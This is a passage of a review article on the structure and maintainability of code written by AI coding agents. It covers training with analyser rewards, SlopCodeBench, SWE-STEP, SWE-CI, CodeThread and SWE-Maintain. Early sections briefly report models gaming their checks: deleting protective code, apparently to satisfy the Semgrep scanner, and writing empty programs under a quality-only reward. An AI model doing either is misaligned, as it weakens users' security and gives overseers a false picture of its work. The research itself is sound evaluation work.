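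In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Kadam cites, models repeatedly revised programs. In one arrangement, each revision also had to pass a check by Semgrep, a scanner that searches code for known patterns. The rate of hidden security degradation rose from 12.5% without this check to 20.8% with it. Removing protective code doesn't trigger any of the scanner's rules, which explains why the check didn't help, but not why the rate rose. Perhaps deleting code was the easiest way to satisfy the scanner.

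Running the program can catch some of these cases if the tests include attacks as well as normal use. In another study in the review, attacks succeeded against 14.5% of the programs in which neither Bandit nor Semgrep had found a problem.

### Rewarding quality in training

The methods so far leave the model unchanged and have to be repeated for each new program. Training could instead make clean code the default. Much of current training for programming uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes programs, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write programs like the ones that scored well.

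Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common method. The model writes a group of programs for the same task. If program i receives reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the reward is 1 for passing all tests and 0 otherwise, the patched museum function and the clean rewrite both receive 1, so they have the same advantage. Because the reward favors neither, the structure of the model's code can change as a side effect of other changes during training. For example, Kadam cites a finding that GRPO is biased towards longer responses, especially incorrect ones. None of the studies in the review measured whether this bias also makes the code longer.

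Rewarding quality alone does not work. In REAL, a model trained this way learned to write empty programs. In another study, a reward based only on Ruff, a Python linter, shortened the output without improving correctness.

To avoid such shortcuts, Kadam used GRPO to train the two Gemma models with a combined reward for passing the tests and having no analyser findings. Here are the results with best-of-four selection, before and after training:

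| | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Issues per 1,000 lines | 19.2 → 12.9 | 20.7 → 14.0 |
| Cognitive complexity | 8.9 → 8.4 | 9.9 → 9.4 |
| Judge's rating (1–5) | 4.48 → 4.51 | 4.27 → 4.44 |
| HumanEval+ | 94.0% → 88.3% | 86.4% → 92.9% |
| New contests | 29.1% → 28.1% | 24.1% → 22.8% |

Training removed about a third of the issues. The small reductions in complexity are within the margin of error, and only the 26B model had a clear gain in the judge's rating. One model's HumanEval+ score rose and the other's fell, while the changes on the new contests are too small to interpret. With a single call and no selection, training reduced issues by 11% for the larger model and 30% for the smaller one. Kadam didn't train a version with a reward for tests alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from the quality reward and how much from more training on programming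 tasks.

An analyser reward also measures only some aspects of structure. Pylint's default rules would flag only missing docstrings in both versions of the museum function, so the two would receive the same reward. REAL has a similar limitation. With its combined reward, 83% of programs passed its quality checks, compared with 51% for ordinary fine-tuning on example programs. But the same detectors supplied the reward and scored the result, and for maintainability the detector was MyPy, which checks whether the types in a program are consistent. Consistent types help a maintainer, but MyPy doesn't check function length, so a 300-line function could pass.

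Developers can also change the examples a model learns from. The SmellCC project used a language model to refactor code smells out of the programs in its training data. A DeepSeek model fine-tuned on the cleaned programs wrote code with 61% fewer SonarQube smells than the same model fine-tuned on the originals. This method gives the model no score to exploit during training, but the result still depends on what SonarQube counts as a smell.

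## Experiments in which agents keep extending their own code

Two extra branches do little harm in a short function that nobody will touch again, but most useful programs keep receiving new requirements, and a coding agent then has to build on the code it already wrote. Orlanski and colleagues designed *SlopCodeBench* to measure how the structure of that code changes over time.

The benchmark has 36 handwritten problems with 196 checkpoints in total, between three and eight per problem. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives a new specification and extends its own program. The rules leave the design to the agent:

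- The specification covers only what a user of the program can observe, such as commands and output. The agent chooses the functions, classes and files.
- The tests stay hidden. The agent sees some examples in the specification, but never the test suite or its results.
- Only the files carry over. Each checkpoint starts in a fresh environment without the earlier conversation, so the agent has to work out from the code how its program works.

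If the researchers replaced the agent's program with a clean reference solution after each checkpoint, a poor early choice would have no later cost.

The agents can still run their programs and write their own tests. The standard prompt is an instruction to satisfy the specification completely, followed by "That is all you need to do." Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models this way, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since replaced. All the code was in Python.

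### A code searcher in five checkpoints

One of the problems, `code_search`, asks for a command-line tool that searches source code according to a list of rules.

| Checkpoint | New requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Search Python files for exact text or a regular expression (a pattern for matching text) |
| 2 | Search JavaScript and C++ files too, and let each rule name the languages it applies to |
| 3 | Search by code structure, using patterns with placeholders |
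| 4 | Select pieces of code by their role in the syntax, and fix matches automatically |
| 5 | Add Go, Rust and Java |

The third checkpoint introduces patterns such as `$X == $X`, which should find any comparison of an expression with itself because both placeholders have to match the same text. The expression can be long and contain other expressions, so the tool needs some understanding of syntax in three languages, and a program built around searching plain text has no obvious place for that.

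Checkpoints 2 and 5 test a different choice, which is where the first version keeps everything specific to Python. If it is all in one place, adding another language takes little more than another entry there. If assumptions about Python are scattered through the program, the agent has to find and change each of them, and do so again for the next three languages.

In one agent's final solution, a function named `find_matches_in_file` had grown to 117 lines. It picks a search method based on the rule's type, loops over the results, checks the type again to handle structural patterns, and then walks the syntax tree to handle selectors. The agent had added a branch to it for each new kind of rule. Writing a separate function for each kind, all returning matches in one format, would have made this one much simpler.

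### From the first checkpoint to the last

Structural erosion, the share of complexity in functions with a cyclomatic complexity (CC) above 10, rose in 77% of the agents' runs. Verbosity, the share of wasteful or duplicated lines, rose in 75.5%. Other averages also worsened:

| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Functions with a CC of at least 10 | 3.6 | 23.7 |
| Highest CC of any function | 27.5 | 69.0 |
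| Checkpoints that pass the core tests | 64.6% | 35.5% |

The number of complex functions would rise as the program grows, even if code quality stayed the same. Growth doesn't explain the highest cyclomatic complexity (CC) as easily, because a program can gain features without any single function needing 69 independent paths.

Claude Opus 4.7's solution to the `forge` problem shows how such a function develops. At the first checkpoint, its `main` function had 38 lines and a CC of 13, and used Python's standard library to read the command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, it had 240 lines and a CC of 92. The agent had replaced the library with its own loop, in which each of seven options had two branches, one for the form `--role admin` and one for `--role=admin`. The standard library accepts both forms automatically. Even without the library, one helper function could have handled all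 seven options.

The increase in verbosity came mostly from agents repeating code instead of sharing it. Structural duplication grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%, so the agents' line-by-line style hardly changed.

The average cost of a checkpoint grew by a factor of 2.2, although the agents changed a smaller share of the code as they went on. Part of the increase probably came from reading a longer program.

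No agent passed every test at every checkpoint of any problem. Poor structure may have caused the fall in core passes, but later requirements may also be harder. Orlanski and colleagues didn't have agents attempt the late checkpoints from a clean program, which would have separated the two explanations.

### How much was there from the start

The word "decay" suggests good code that goes bad, but the published averages point to a different history. Erosion averages 0.68 over all the agents' checkpoints and grows by 0.0264 per checkpoint. A problem has 196/36 ≈ 5.4 checkpoints on average, so a typical run includes 4.4 extensions. Over a whole run, erosion would grow by about

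4.4 × 0.0264 ≈ 0.12.

If growth were steady, erosion would rise from roughly 0.62 to 0.74 and verbosity from about 0.41 to 0.47. These are rough estimates, since problems differ in length and growth may not be steady, but they suggest that most of the erosion and verbosity is already present in the first version. The figures for the highest CC are consistent with this, as the most complex function already has an average CC of 27.5 before the agent extends anything.

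On these measures, the agents' initial code is poorly structured and gets moderately worse as they extend it. How poor the initial code is depends on what it is compared with.

### The comparison with human repositories

For comparison with human code, Orlanski and colleagues measured 13,667 commits from 473 Python repositories. The table shows the latest sampled commit of each repository, grouped by GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity.

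| Code | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 stars | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 100 to 1,000 stars | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 stars | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Over 10,000 stars | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| All repositories | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Agents' checkpoints | 0.44 | 0.68 |

The agents' code is 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded. Only 18 of the 473 repositories exceed the agents' average verbosity.

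In the table, hobby projects with few stars score about the same as famous frameworks, so the polish that comes with popularity can't explain the gap between the agents' code and the repositories. This partly answers the objection that the agents wrote small new programs, while many of the repositories are mature projects that people have reviewed and tidied for years.

But stars don't measure size or age, and one tangled `main` raises a small program's erosion far more than a large library's. A better comparison would match the agents' programs with human projects of similar length.

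The type of program also matters. Many of the benchmark's problems require command-line tools or web services with strict input rules, and checking input takes many branches. The human sample covers a wider range of programs. Among its well-known projects, erosion is 0.209 in the web framework Flask, 0.407 in the machine-learning library scikit-learn and 0.441 in the scientific library SciPy. SciPy's score is about twice Flask's, a gap as large as the average one between agents and people.

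Some of the "human" code may come from AI. Among 321 repositories with enough commits before and after January 2024, the median increase was 0.014 in erosion and 0.002 in verbosity. Even if AI caused all of these increases, subtracting them would hardly change the comparison.

The difference in level is therefore credible, though its exact size is uncertain. The difference in speed is much less credible. Orlanski and colleagues report that agents' erosion grows 5.0 times as fast per checkpoint as that of the human repositories, and their verbosity 6.6 times as fast. In the human data, however, a "checkpoint" is a sampled commit, so each step includes all the work between two samples, and its length depends on how many commits the researchers chose to sample. With six samples per repository instead of about 30, each step would cover roughly five times as much history, and the same repositories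 would appear to erode about five times as fast per checkpoint.

The share of histories that get worse depends less directly on the length of a step. Erosion increased in 77% of agent runs and 53% of human repositories, a moderate gap. The gap for verbosity is small, with increases in 75.5% of agent runs and 68% of human repositories.

### What a better prompt changes

Orlanski and colleagues also tried two longer prompts with three OpenAI models. The anti-slop prompt lists habits to avoid, including unnecessary defensive checks, variables used only once, trivial wrappers, heavy nesting and "god functions" that do everything. The plan-first prompt contains instructions to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then refactor. It also repeats much of the anti-slop list, so its results don't isolate the effect of planning.

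In this table, "strict passes" are checkpoints at which the program passes all current and earlier tests.

| Model | Prompt | Strict passes | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Standard | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
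| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

The anti-slop prompt reduced average erosion by a third to more than half. With it, erosion was 0.28 for GPT-5.4 and 0.21 for GPT-5.5, both below the human average of 0.34. GPT-5.5's verbosity was 0.21, close to the human figure of 0.19. The claim that agents' code is twice as eroded as human code therefore applies to agents whose prompt asks only for a program that meets the specification.

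Some of the improvement may be specific to the measures, because the prompt warns against single-use variables and trivial wrappers, and the verbosity patterns match similar things. A reviewer who didn't know which prompt had produced each program could judge whether the code was also easier to change.

The prompts did much less to slow the decline. Quality still worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, and only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended with better scores than it started with. The anti-slop prompt's wording may be partly responsible, because from the second checkpoint on it tells the agent to "focus only on adding in the new features", which discourages it from reorganising older code. But quality also declined with the plan-first prompt, which asks for refactoring every time.

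Strict passes fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 with plan-first. This is weak evidence that making code cleaner makes it less correct. The largest drop, from 14.8% to 8.2% for GPT-5.5 with plan-first, is a difference of 13 checkpoints between single runs, and one early mistake can account for several of them. The share of checkpoints passing the core tests changed less, by between −3.6 and +1.5 points. Cost rose in all six comparisons, by about 12% on average.

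*SlopCodeBench* shows what happens when requirements change and an agent has to decide for itself when it is done. It doesn't measure the effect of test feedback, because the agents never see the test suite. Feedback from a good test suite might make the code more tangled, as repairs pile up, or it might make refactoring safer by revealing mistakes immediately.

### Test feedback on existing projects

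In *Beyond Isolated Tasks*, Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues (2026) do give agents test results. Their benchmark, SWE-STEP, contains 168 tasks, each a chain of 3 to 11 pull requests, which are sets of changes that developers propose for a project. The tasks are built from 963 pull requests from six open-source Python projects.

The agent isn't allowed to run the tests itself. It works for up to 40 steps, and then the harness runs the official tests and returns the errors. The agent gets up to three such cycles per pull request. In the sequential setting, its code and the conversation both carry over to the next request. In the isolated setting, every request starts from the developers' own code. A third setting provides all the requirements at once. On a subset of 15 tasks with 80 pull requests, the agents completed these shares:

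| Model | Isolated | In sequence | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.3% | 43.8% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 56.3% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.8% | 43.8% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.3% | 31.3% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 43.8% | 32.5% | 37.5% |

All five models did worse in sequence, by 7.5 to 22.5 points. Shastry and colleagues attribute the drop to "spillover" from earlier bugs and technical debt, but their error analysis suggests another cause. In 20 of 45 failures by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent had returned to an earlier request instead of working on the current one. This is a problem with the conversation and could happen even in a clean codebase.

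Another experiment, with the agent Aider, supports this explanation. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the program passed 38.5% of the tests for new behaviour in isolation and 21.4% in sequence. When the researchers cleared the conversation after each request but kept the code, the figure rose to 37.8%. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini showed a similar pattern. These averages need checking because the project-by-project results for the cleared-conversation runs are identical to those of a different experiment in the paper.

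For code quality, SWE-STEP has a better human baseline than *SlopCodeBench* because it compares the agent's code with what developers wrote for the same pull requests. Shastry and colleagues tracked cognitive complexity and SonarQube's estimate of technical debt over the longer chains. In the projects Conan, Haystack and Moto, the agents generally added more complexity than the developers, whose changes sometimes reduced it. Gemini 3 Pro on Haystack is the most informative case because it completed all seven pull requests, so unfinished work can't explain why its code ended with much more technical debt than the human version.

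The conference version of *Beyond Isolated Tasks* concludes that agents "steadily degrade repository health", which is too strong for the evidence. The quality analysis uses only chains of more than five pull requests from a 15-task subset. In three of the projects, DVC, pandas and SQLGlot, the agents' scores were often flat or erratic, partly because the agents failed to write the necessary code.

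Shastry and colleagues analysed code quality only in the sequential setting. They used the setting that gave agents all the requirements at once to compare correctness, so they didn't test whether building in stages harms structure.

### A loop driven by failing tests

*SWE-CI* comes closer to a long write-run-fix loop. Each of its 100 tasks starts from an old version of a real Python project, and the goal is to pass the tests of a later version. The two versions are 233 days and 71 commits apart on average. One round works like this:

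1. The harness runs the tests of the later version.
2. A model in the role of architect reads the failures and the code, and writes down up to five urgent requirements.
3. A model in the role of programmer changes the code to meet them.
4. The next round starts from the changed code, up to a limit of 20 rounds.

The programmer can't run the tests, so execution feedback reaches it only through the architect's document.

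When the agents succeeded, all 20 models did worse than the human developers on the Maintainability Index and changed fewer lines. *SWE-CI* interprets the extra human lines as investment in better structure. This is possible, but the programmer's prompt includes instructions to make only necessary changes and not to expand the scope. An agent that follows these instructions will produce small patches and leave awkward code alone. The human developers had no such restriction, and their 71 commits may include refactoring that none of the tests required.

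The models also broke behaviour that had been working. Most got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without causing a regression, and only two Claude Opus models managed more than half. For 12 of the 20 models, regressions became more frequent in later rounds. This is consistent with the code gradually becoming harder to maintain, but later requirements also tend to be harder.

*SWE-CI* tries to capture maintainability with a score based on tests alone. If aᵢ is the progress towards the target after round i, with 1 for reaching it and negative values for falling below the starting point, then

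EvoScore = Σ γⁱaᵢ / Σ γⁱ.

A value of γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight, on the theory that poor structure will eventually slow an agent down. The score usefully measures the consequences of structure instead of its appearance. But raising γ also favors any model that starts slowly and catches up, even if its code is tangled.

### Mistakes that carry over

Other recent benchmarks follow agents through longer chains of tasks but measure only correctness. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also titled *EvoClaw*, reconstructed 98 development goals from the histories of seven projects in five programming languages. Agents scored over 80% on isolated goals but at most 38% when they had to keep building on their own code.

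The size of that drop depends heavily on the scoring. For each goal, recall is the share of new tests that the agent gets to pass. Precision compares the number of tests it fixed, F, with the number it broke, B:

precision = (F + 1) / (F + B + 1).

The score is the harmonic mean of the two. An average goal has about 17 new tests and 6,218 existing ones. Suppose an agent passes all 17 new tests but 50 of the existing ones fail. Precision is then 18/68 ≈ 0.26 and the score is about 0.42, although 99.2% of the existing tests still pass. If nobody repairs those 50 failures, they can also lower the score for later goals.

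This explains why a few unrepaired mistakes can hold down the score of an agent that keeps delivering features. Deng and colleagues found that agents kept implementing new behaviour at a nearly constant rate, but regressions accumulated and the agents' overall scores levelled off. As in SWE-STEP, the agents did worse when they built on their own earlier code than when they started from a clean version. The result is weak evidence about the code's structure, because a simple bug in a well-designed program can also break later tests.

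Agents often fail to repair their code even when feedback points out what is wrong. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, gave 12 models 61 tasks in which simulated feedback added requirements and pointed out unmet ones. The best model completed 72.1% of the tasks, but across all models only 15.4% of failed stages recovered within two revisions. Some repairs were incomplete or caused regressions.

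The newest models have the same difficulty on larger tasks. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 tasks with 5 to 15 steps each, such as writing a Lua interpreter and then upgrading it through successive versions of the language. Models had at least two hours for each step. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8% of the steps but completing every step in only 18.5% of its runs.

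Many steps include visible tests that the agent can run, but the result depends mostly on hidden tests. Agents typically stopped once the visible tests or their own tests passed. In one task on web-page layout, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every visible test but calculated the size of floating elements incorrectly. Only 2 visible tests covered such elements, compared with 22 hidden ones. The agent therefore started the next step from code with an undetected error.

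Across all nine models, steps passed 70.2% of the time after a successful step and 14.1% of the time after a failed one. Inherited faults probably explain some of this gap, but so does task difficulty, since a model that struggles with one step of an interpreter will often struggle with the next. Zeng and colleagues propose separating these two causes by starting each step from a correct reference solution.

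## Does the hidden decay make later work fail?

Researchers can test whether tangled code contributes to falling pass rates like those in *SlopCodeBench* by giving an agent the same later task twice and changing only the code it builds on. In such experiments, agents often do worse when building on agent-written code, but the usual measures of complexity and length mostly don't explain why.

### The same task on human code and agent code

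Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, built this comparison from existing benchmarks. Their method, CodeThread, turns one benchmark task into two steps:

1. The researchers take the project as it was before the developers resolved the benchmark's issue. They delete the bodies of the functions concerned but keep the names and parameters.
2. A language model describes what each deleted function should do, including its errors and edge cases.
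3. A coding agent writes the functions again from this description.
4. A filter keeps the task only if the new functions pass every test that the developers' version passes and still fail every test for the benchmark issue.
5. An agent with the same model then works on the benchmark issue twice, once starting from the developers' functions and once from the agent's. The benchmark's own tests decide whether it succeeds.

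The filter ensures that the two starting points give the same test results and that the second step still has something to solve. But in bug-fix tasks, the developers' function contains the bug, so the filter removes the task if the agent happens to write the function correctly. The comparison therefore leaves out cases in which the agent's code was clearly better.

Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may bias the selection, but write that it keeps a large majority of tasks. Going by their counts, it appears to keep about half, since 704 of 1,377 tasks remained for GLM 4.7 and 754 for MiniMax M2.5.

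They tested four models in SWE-agent on two bug-fix benchmarks (SWE-bench Verified and Multilingual), one with mixed tasks (SWE-Bench Pro) and one with new features (FeatBench). For tasks that passed the filter for all four models, the table shows the percentage solved on human code and then on agent code. The totals and most of the task counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Benchmark (tasks) | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
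|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified (99) | 71.7 → 66.7 | 62.6 → 61.6 | 65.7 → 62.6 | 74.7 → 68.7 |
| Multilingual (32) | 53.1 → 50.0 | 46.9 → 50.0 | 62.5 → 59.4 | 65.6 → 62.5 |
| Pro (259) | 46.3 → 38.6 | 39.0 → 39.8 | 45.2 → 32.0 | 43.6 → 36.7 |
| FeatBench (16) | 50.0 → 56.2 | 56.2 → 43.8 | 62.5 → 56.2 | 56.2 → 56.2 |
| All (406) | 53.2 → 47.0 | 46.1 → 46.1 | 52.2 → 42.6 | 53.4 → 47.3 |

Agent code did worse in 12 of the 16 combinations and as well or better in the other four. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. Several of the differences come from only one or two tasks. FeatBench has 16 tasks, so Claude's gain of 6.2 points there is a single task and GPT-5's loss of 12.5 points is two. Every difference on Multilingual is also a single task.

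The totals are more reliable, and they show that not every model did worse on agent code. GPT-5 solved 187 tasks on human code and 187 on agent code, while the other three models lost 6 to 10 points.

Averaged over the models, the drop was 4.05 points for bug fixes, 6.25 for new features and 8.21 for refactoring. The refactoring average comes from 70 tasks, and results for individual models ranged from a gain of 2.9 points for GPT-5 to a loss of 15.7 for GLM.

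The agents ran only once per task and starting point, so chance affects individual results. Across all the tasks each model attempted, the agent succeeded from only one of the two starting points in 454 cases, 292 from human code and 162 from agent code. Chance would produce many such cases even if the starting code were identical, but it should split them about evenly, and this split is too uneven to be due to chance.

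### What set the failures apart

*Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, apparently an earlier version of the same work, reports that complexity and verbosity also increased more in the agents' code. Tangled code is therefore the obvious possible cause of later failures.

Patel and colleagues tested this with a logistic regression on 405 of the disagreements. The regression estimates how various properties change the odds that the run on human code was the successful one. An odds ratio of 1 means no association, and a higher ratio means that the property goes with failure on agent code. The first four rows compare the agent's first step with the developers' version:

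| Property | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cyclomatic complexity (CC) | 0.92 | 0.53–1.61 |
| Higher cognitive complexity | 1.00 | 0.67–1.48 |
| Higher Halstead volume | 1.03 | 0.69–1.53 |
| More lines of code | 0.92 | 0.53–1.61 |
| Changed input checks or error handling | 1.83 | 1.15–2.92 |
| More lines after the second step | 1.88 | 1.02–3.46 |
| Task easier for the other models | 1.42 | 1.12–1.78 |

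Changes to input checks and error handling predicted which version would fail, but none of the classic metrics for the inherited code did. With an odds ratio of 1.83, if human code won 55% of the disagreements without such a change, it would win 69% with one. The extra lines after the second step are harder to interpret, because an agent struggling with a task may write more code.

An invented example based on the museum function illustrates what can change. Suppose `EXTRA` holds the surcharge for each day of the week, and two versions look it up differently:

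```python
extra = EXTRA[day]          # version 1
extra = EXTRA.get(day, 0)   # version 2
```

Both versions give the same price on all seven days, so both pass the museum's tests. The two lines also have the same CC and almost the same length. For a misspelled day such as "Sundy", version 1 stops with an error and version 2 charges the weekday price. If the next task is to reject bookings with an invalid day, an agent working on version 1 only has to handle the existing error, while an agent working on version 2 has to notice that no error occurs.

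The real cases are similar. In one C program, the developers' function returned zero when it failed to move part of a database to another server. For certain errors, the agent's version printed a message and continued, which later made a test fail. In a TypeScript project, the agent disabled a menu option that the developers left clickable. It disabled a new option the same way in the second step, so a dialog never opened and all nine follow-up tests failed.

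This explanation covers only part of the gap. A language model acting as judge examined 262 tasks that the agent had solved only on human code and where the first steps differed in more than style. The difference persisted after the second step in 86% of these tasks, but the judge attributed the failure to it in only 54 (20.6%) and classified 195 failures (74.4%) as unrelated.

Many of those 195 may be ordinary run-to-run variation. If chance explains the 162 cases in which only agent code led to success, it should explain about as many of the 292 opposite cases. About 130 failures would then need another explanation, and the 54 traced ones would be a substantial part of them.

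The regression is also fairly weak evidence. It tested twelve properties, and the result for input checks (p = 0.011) wouldn't be significant after a strict correction for twelve tests. That result did hold when a second model was the judge, and a human auditor confirmed 48 of 50 labels after seeing the judge's reasoning. The null results are uncertain too. The intervals for CC and line count extend to 1.61, and the four metrics overlap so much that a regression can't easily separate their effects.

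The experiment may also have caused some of the changed behaviour. If the model-written description gets an edge case wrong, an agent that follows it will handle that case differently from the developers. The follow-up tests come from people extending their own version, so code that handles errors in a different but reasonable way can fail those tests.

Even so, the result suggests that some of what looks like structural decay is behaviour that no test covered. Splitting up long functions wouldn't restore a missing error, but a test with invalid input would have exposed it before the second step.

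### Inherited bugs

CodeThread excludes first steps that fail the existing tests, but in ordinary use nothing removes these failures. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes them. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third tasks both on code containing the developers' earlier changes and on code containing their own.

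Five coding systems, each with GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, produced 1,996 pairs of results. In this table, a task counts as solved if the code passes its hidden tests and those of all earlier tasks:

| State of the agent's own earlier code | Pairs | Solved from developers' code | Solved from own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
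| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

The disadvantage appears only where the agent's earlier code was already failing. Part of the gap in the first row comes from the scoring, because an old failure counts against the new task until someone fixes it. But the agents also solved the new task itself 7.6 points less often when they started from failing code.

Most of these failures involve incorrect or missing behaviour rather than awkward structure. In 28% of them, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. In one project, an agent had to write a function that reads a patch from a string. Its code lost the line endings when it split the text, so it failed the hidden tests. The agent copied the same logic into another function for the next task and failed again, but it solved that task when it started from the developers' code.

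The agents couldn't see the hidden tests, so they weren't told that their earlier work was wrong. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark of evolving features, reports that agents didn't notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. They repaired it in 34 of the 50 cases where they did notice it. The agents' own tests often passed even when the new feature was wrong. Of the 713 stages that followed a failure and ended with the agent's tests passing, only 24.5% passed the hidden tests for the new feature.

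Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt agents leave behind is mainly failing tests, not code that is harder to maintain. A modest disadvantage is still possible, because SWE-Maintain estimates a loss of 1.4 points for the new task alone, with an interval from a loss of 4.0 to a gain of 1.1. In CodeThread, agent code that passed the tests still lowered the success rate by about 5.5 points on average, so the two results conflict less than they first seem to.

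The tasks also differ. In CodeThread, the second step usually concerns the functions the agent has just rewritten, so any change in their behaviour is likely to affect that step. In SWE-Maintain, the typical developer patch changes 17 lines, and 55 of the 200 later tasks don't depend on the earlier ones.

In SWE-Maintain, too, code that passed its tests was sometimes a poor basis for later work. One agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. The developers defined the missing names for the whole module, while the agent corrected only the lines the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Code the developers added later relied on the module-wide definition, so it crashed on the agent's version. The agent's smaller change would probably have scored better on a structural metric.

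Pan and colleagues did not find that the size or complexity of the agents' changes, or the number of dependent functions, predicted when the changes would interfere with later work. However, there were only 36 cases of interference, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Simpler changes were associated with more cases in which the agent succeeded only when it started from its own code.

### Changing only the structure

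Human and agent code differ in many ways at once. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) varied the structure of code while keeping its behaviour the same. Agents made six pairs of codebases by either degrading clean code or cleaning up messy code, and the tests passed throughout. Degrading included merging helper functions into their callers, copying logic and adding dead code.

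Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted 33 tasks, ten times each on the cleaner code and ten times each on the messier code. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code, so tidier structure didn't make it more successful. Tidier structure did make the agent slightly more efficient, as it read 7.1% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

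The saving came from tasks that spanned several modules, where the agent read 10.7% fewer tokens. For tasks centred on one very complex function or class, it read 1.8% more, because cleaning had often split the logic into several smaller functions, which the agent then had to find.

Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the analyser that defined "clean" in the study, and they built the codebases and wrote the tasks. The unchanged pass rate is more credible because it doesn't help sell an analyser. However, a model that already passes 92% of the tests has little room to improve. Each task was also a single change, and tangled code might do more harm after ten changes.

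*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested this over several steps with *SlopCodeBench*. After each edit, the harness listed changed functions with a CC above 6 and asked the agent to simplify them. It also listed changed lines that the agent's own tests didn't run. A comparison group received the same general instructions without the measurements.

The feedback removed nearly all structural erosion, which fell from 0.70 to about 0.01 with GPT-6 Luna. But the share of hidden tests passed at the final checkpoint changed by −1.7 points on average across four models, with an interval from −3.6 to +0.1. This result agrees with the near-zero correlation that Orlanski and colleagues found between erosion and passing the next checkpoint. It is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the erosion instead of only observing it.

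The code may have improved less than the score suggests. When Chapados and colleagues merged helper functions that were used only once back into their callers, only 8% to 18% of the difference in erosion remained for three of the models. But total branching fell by 14% to 21%, so the agents also removed some real complexity. The researchers expect simpler code to help in much larger projects or over longer sequences of changes, which is plausible, but their experiment can't test it.

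The clearest evidence that structure predicts failure comes from refactoring, where changing the structure is the task. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) reports that AI refactoring broke programs less often when they scored higher on CodeHealth, a maintainability metric calibrated to human readers.

*From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) compared a basic refactoring prompt with one guided by the metric. On code with a score of 9, the guided prompt produced effective refactorings 26 to 34 percentage points more often. At a score of 5, it did 1 point better in C++ but 8 points worse in Java and 25 points worse in Python, because its more ambitious edits broke behaviour more often. Few programs scored that low, so the exact figures are unreliable.

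For other work, static scores seem better at predicting cost. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), which studied 465 pull requests made by agents, found that the CodeHealth score was associated with the number of tokens reviewing agents used. Trivedi and Schmitt's small saving and Orlanski and colleagues' correlations with the cost of the next step fit the same pattern.

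All of these experiments had AI do the later work. By contrast, in *Echoes of AI* (2025), a controlled experiment with 151 participants, a different group of developers extended existing programs without AI help. Whether the original author had used an AI assistant made no significant difference to how long the second group took or how good their code was. The original authors who used AI were mostly professionals working with an assistant, so the result may not apply to code that an agent wrote alone.

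### Checking for a particular design

General metrics may measure the wrong properties. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a separate structural check for each task. The benchmark has 21 small C++ projects, each with a change request that makes a particular shortcut tempting. A solution must pass both hidden functional tests, which check its behaviour, and a hidden script, or probe, which checks whether it uses the shortcut.

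In one project, a module validates filters written in a structured format. The task is to also accept filters typed as text, such as `status=open`. The intended solution converts the text into the structured format and passes it to the module. The shortcut is to write a second set of validation rules, which somebody would then have to keep consistent with the first. None of the 23 model setups passed this task.

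Overall, the setups passed 36.2% of their attempts. The rates for some of the design properties were:

| Design property | Passed tests and probe |
|---|---|
| Avoiding unnecessary dependencies between modules | 4.3% |
| Keeping responsibilities separate | 15.2% |
| Working through narrow, interchangeable interfaces | 26.1% |
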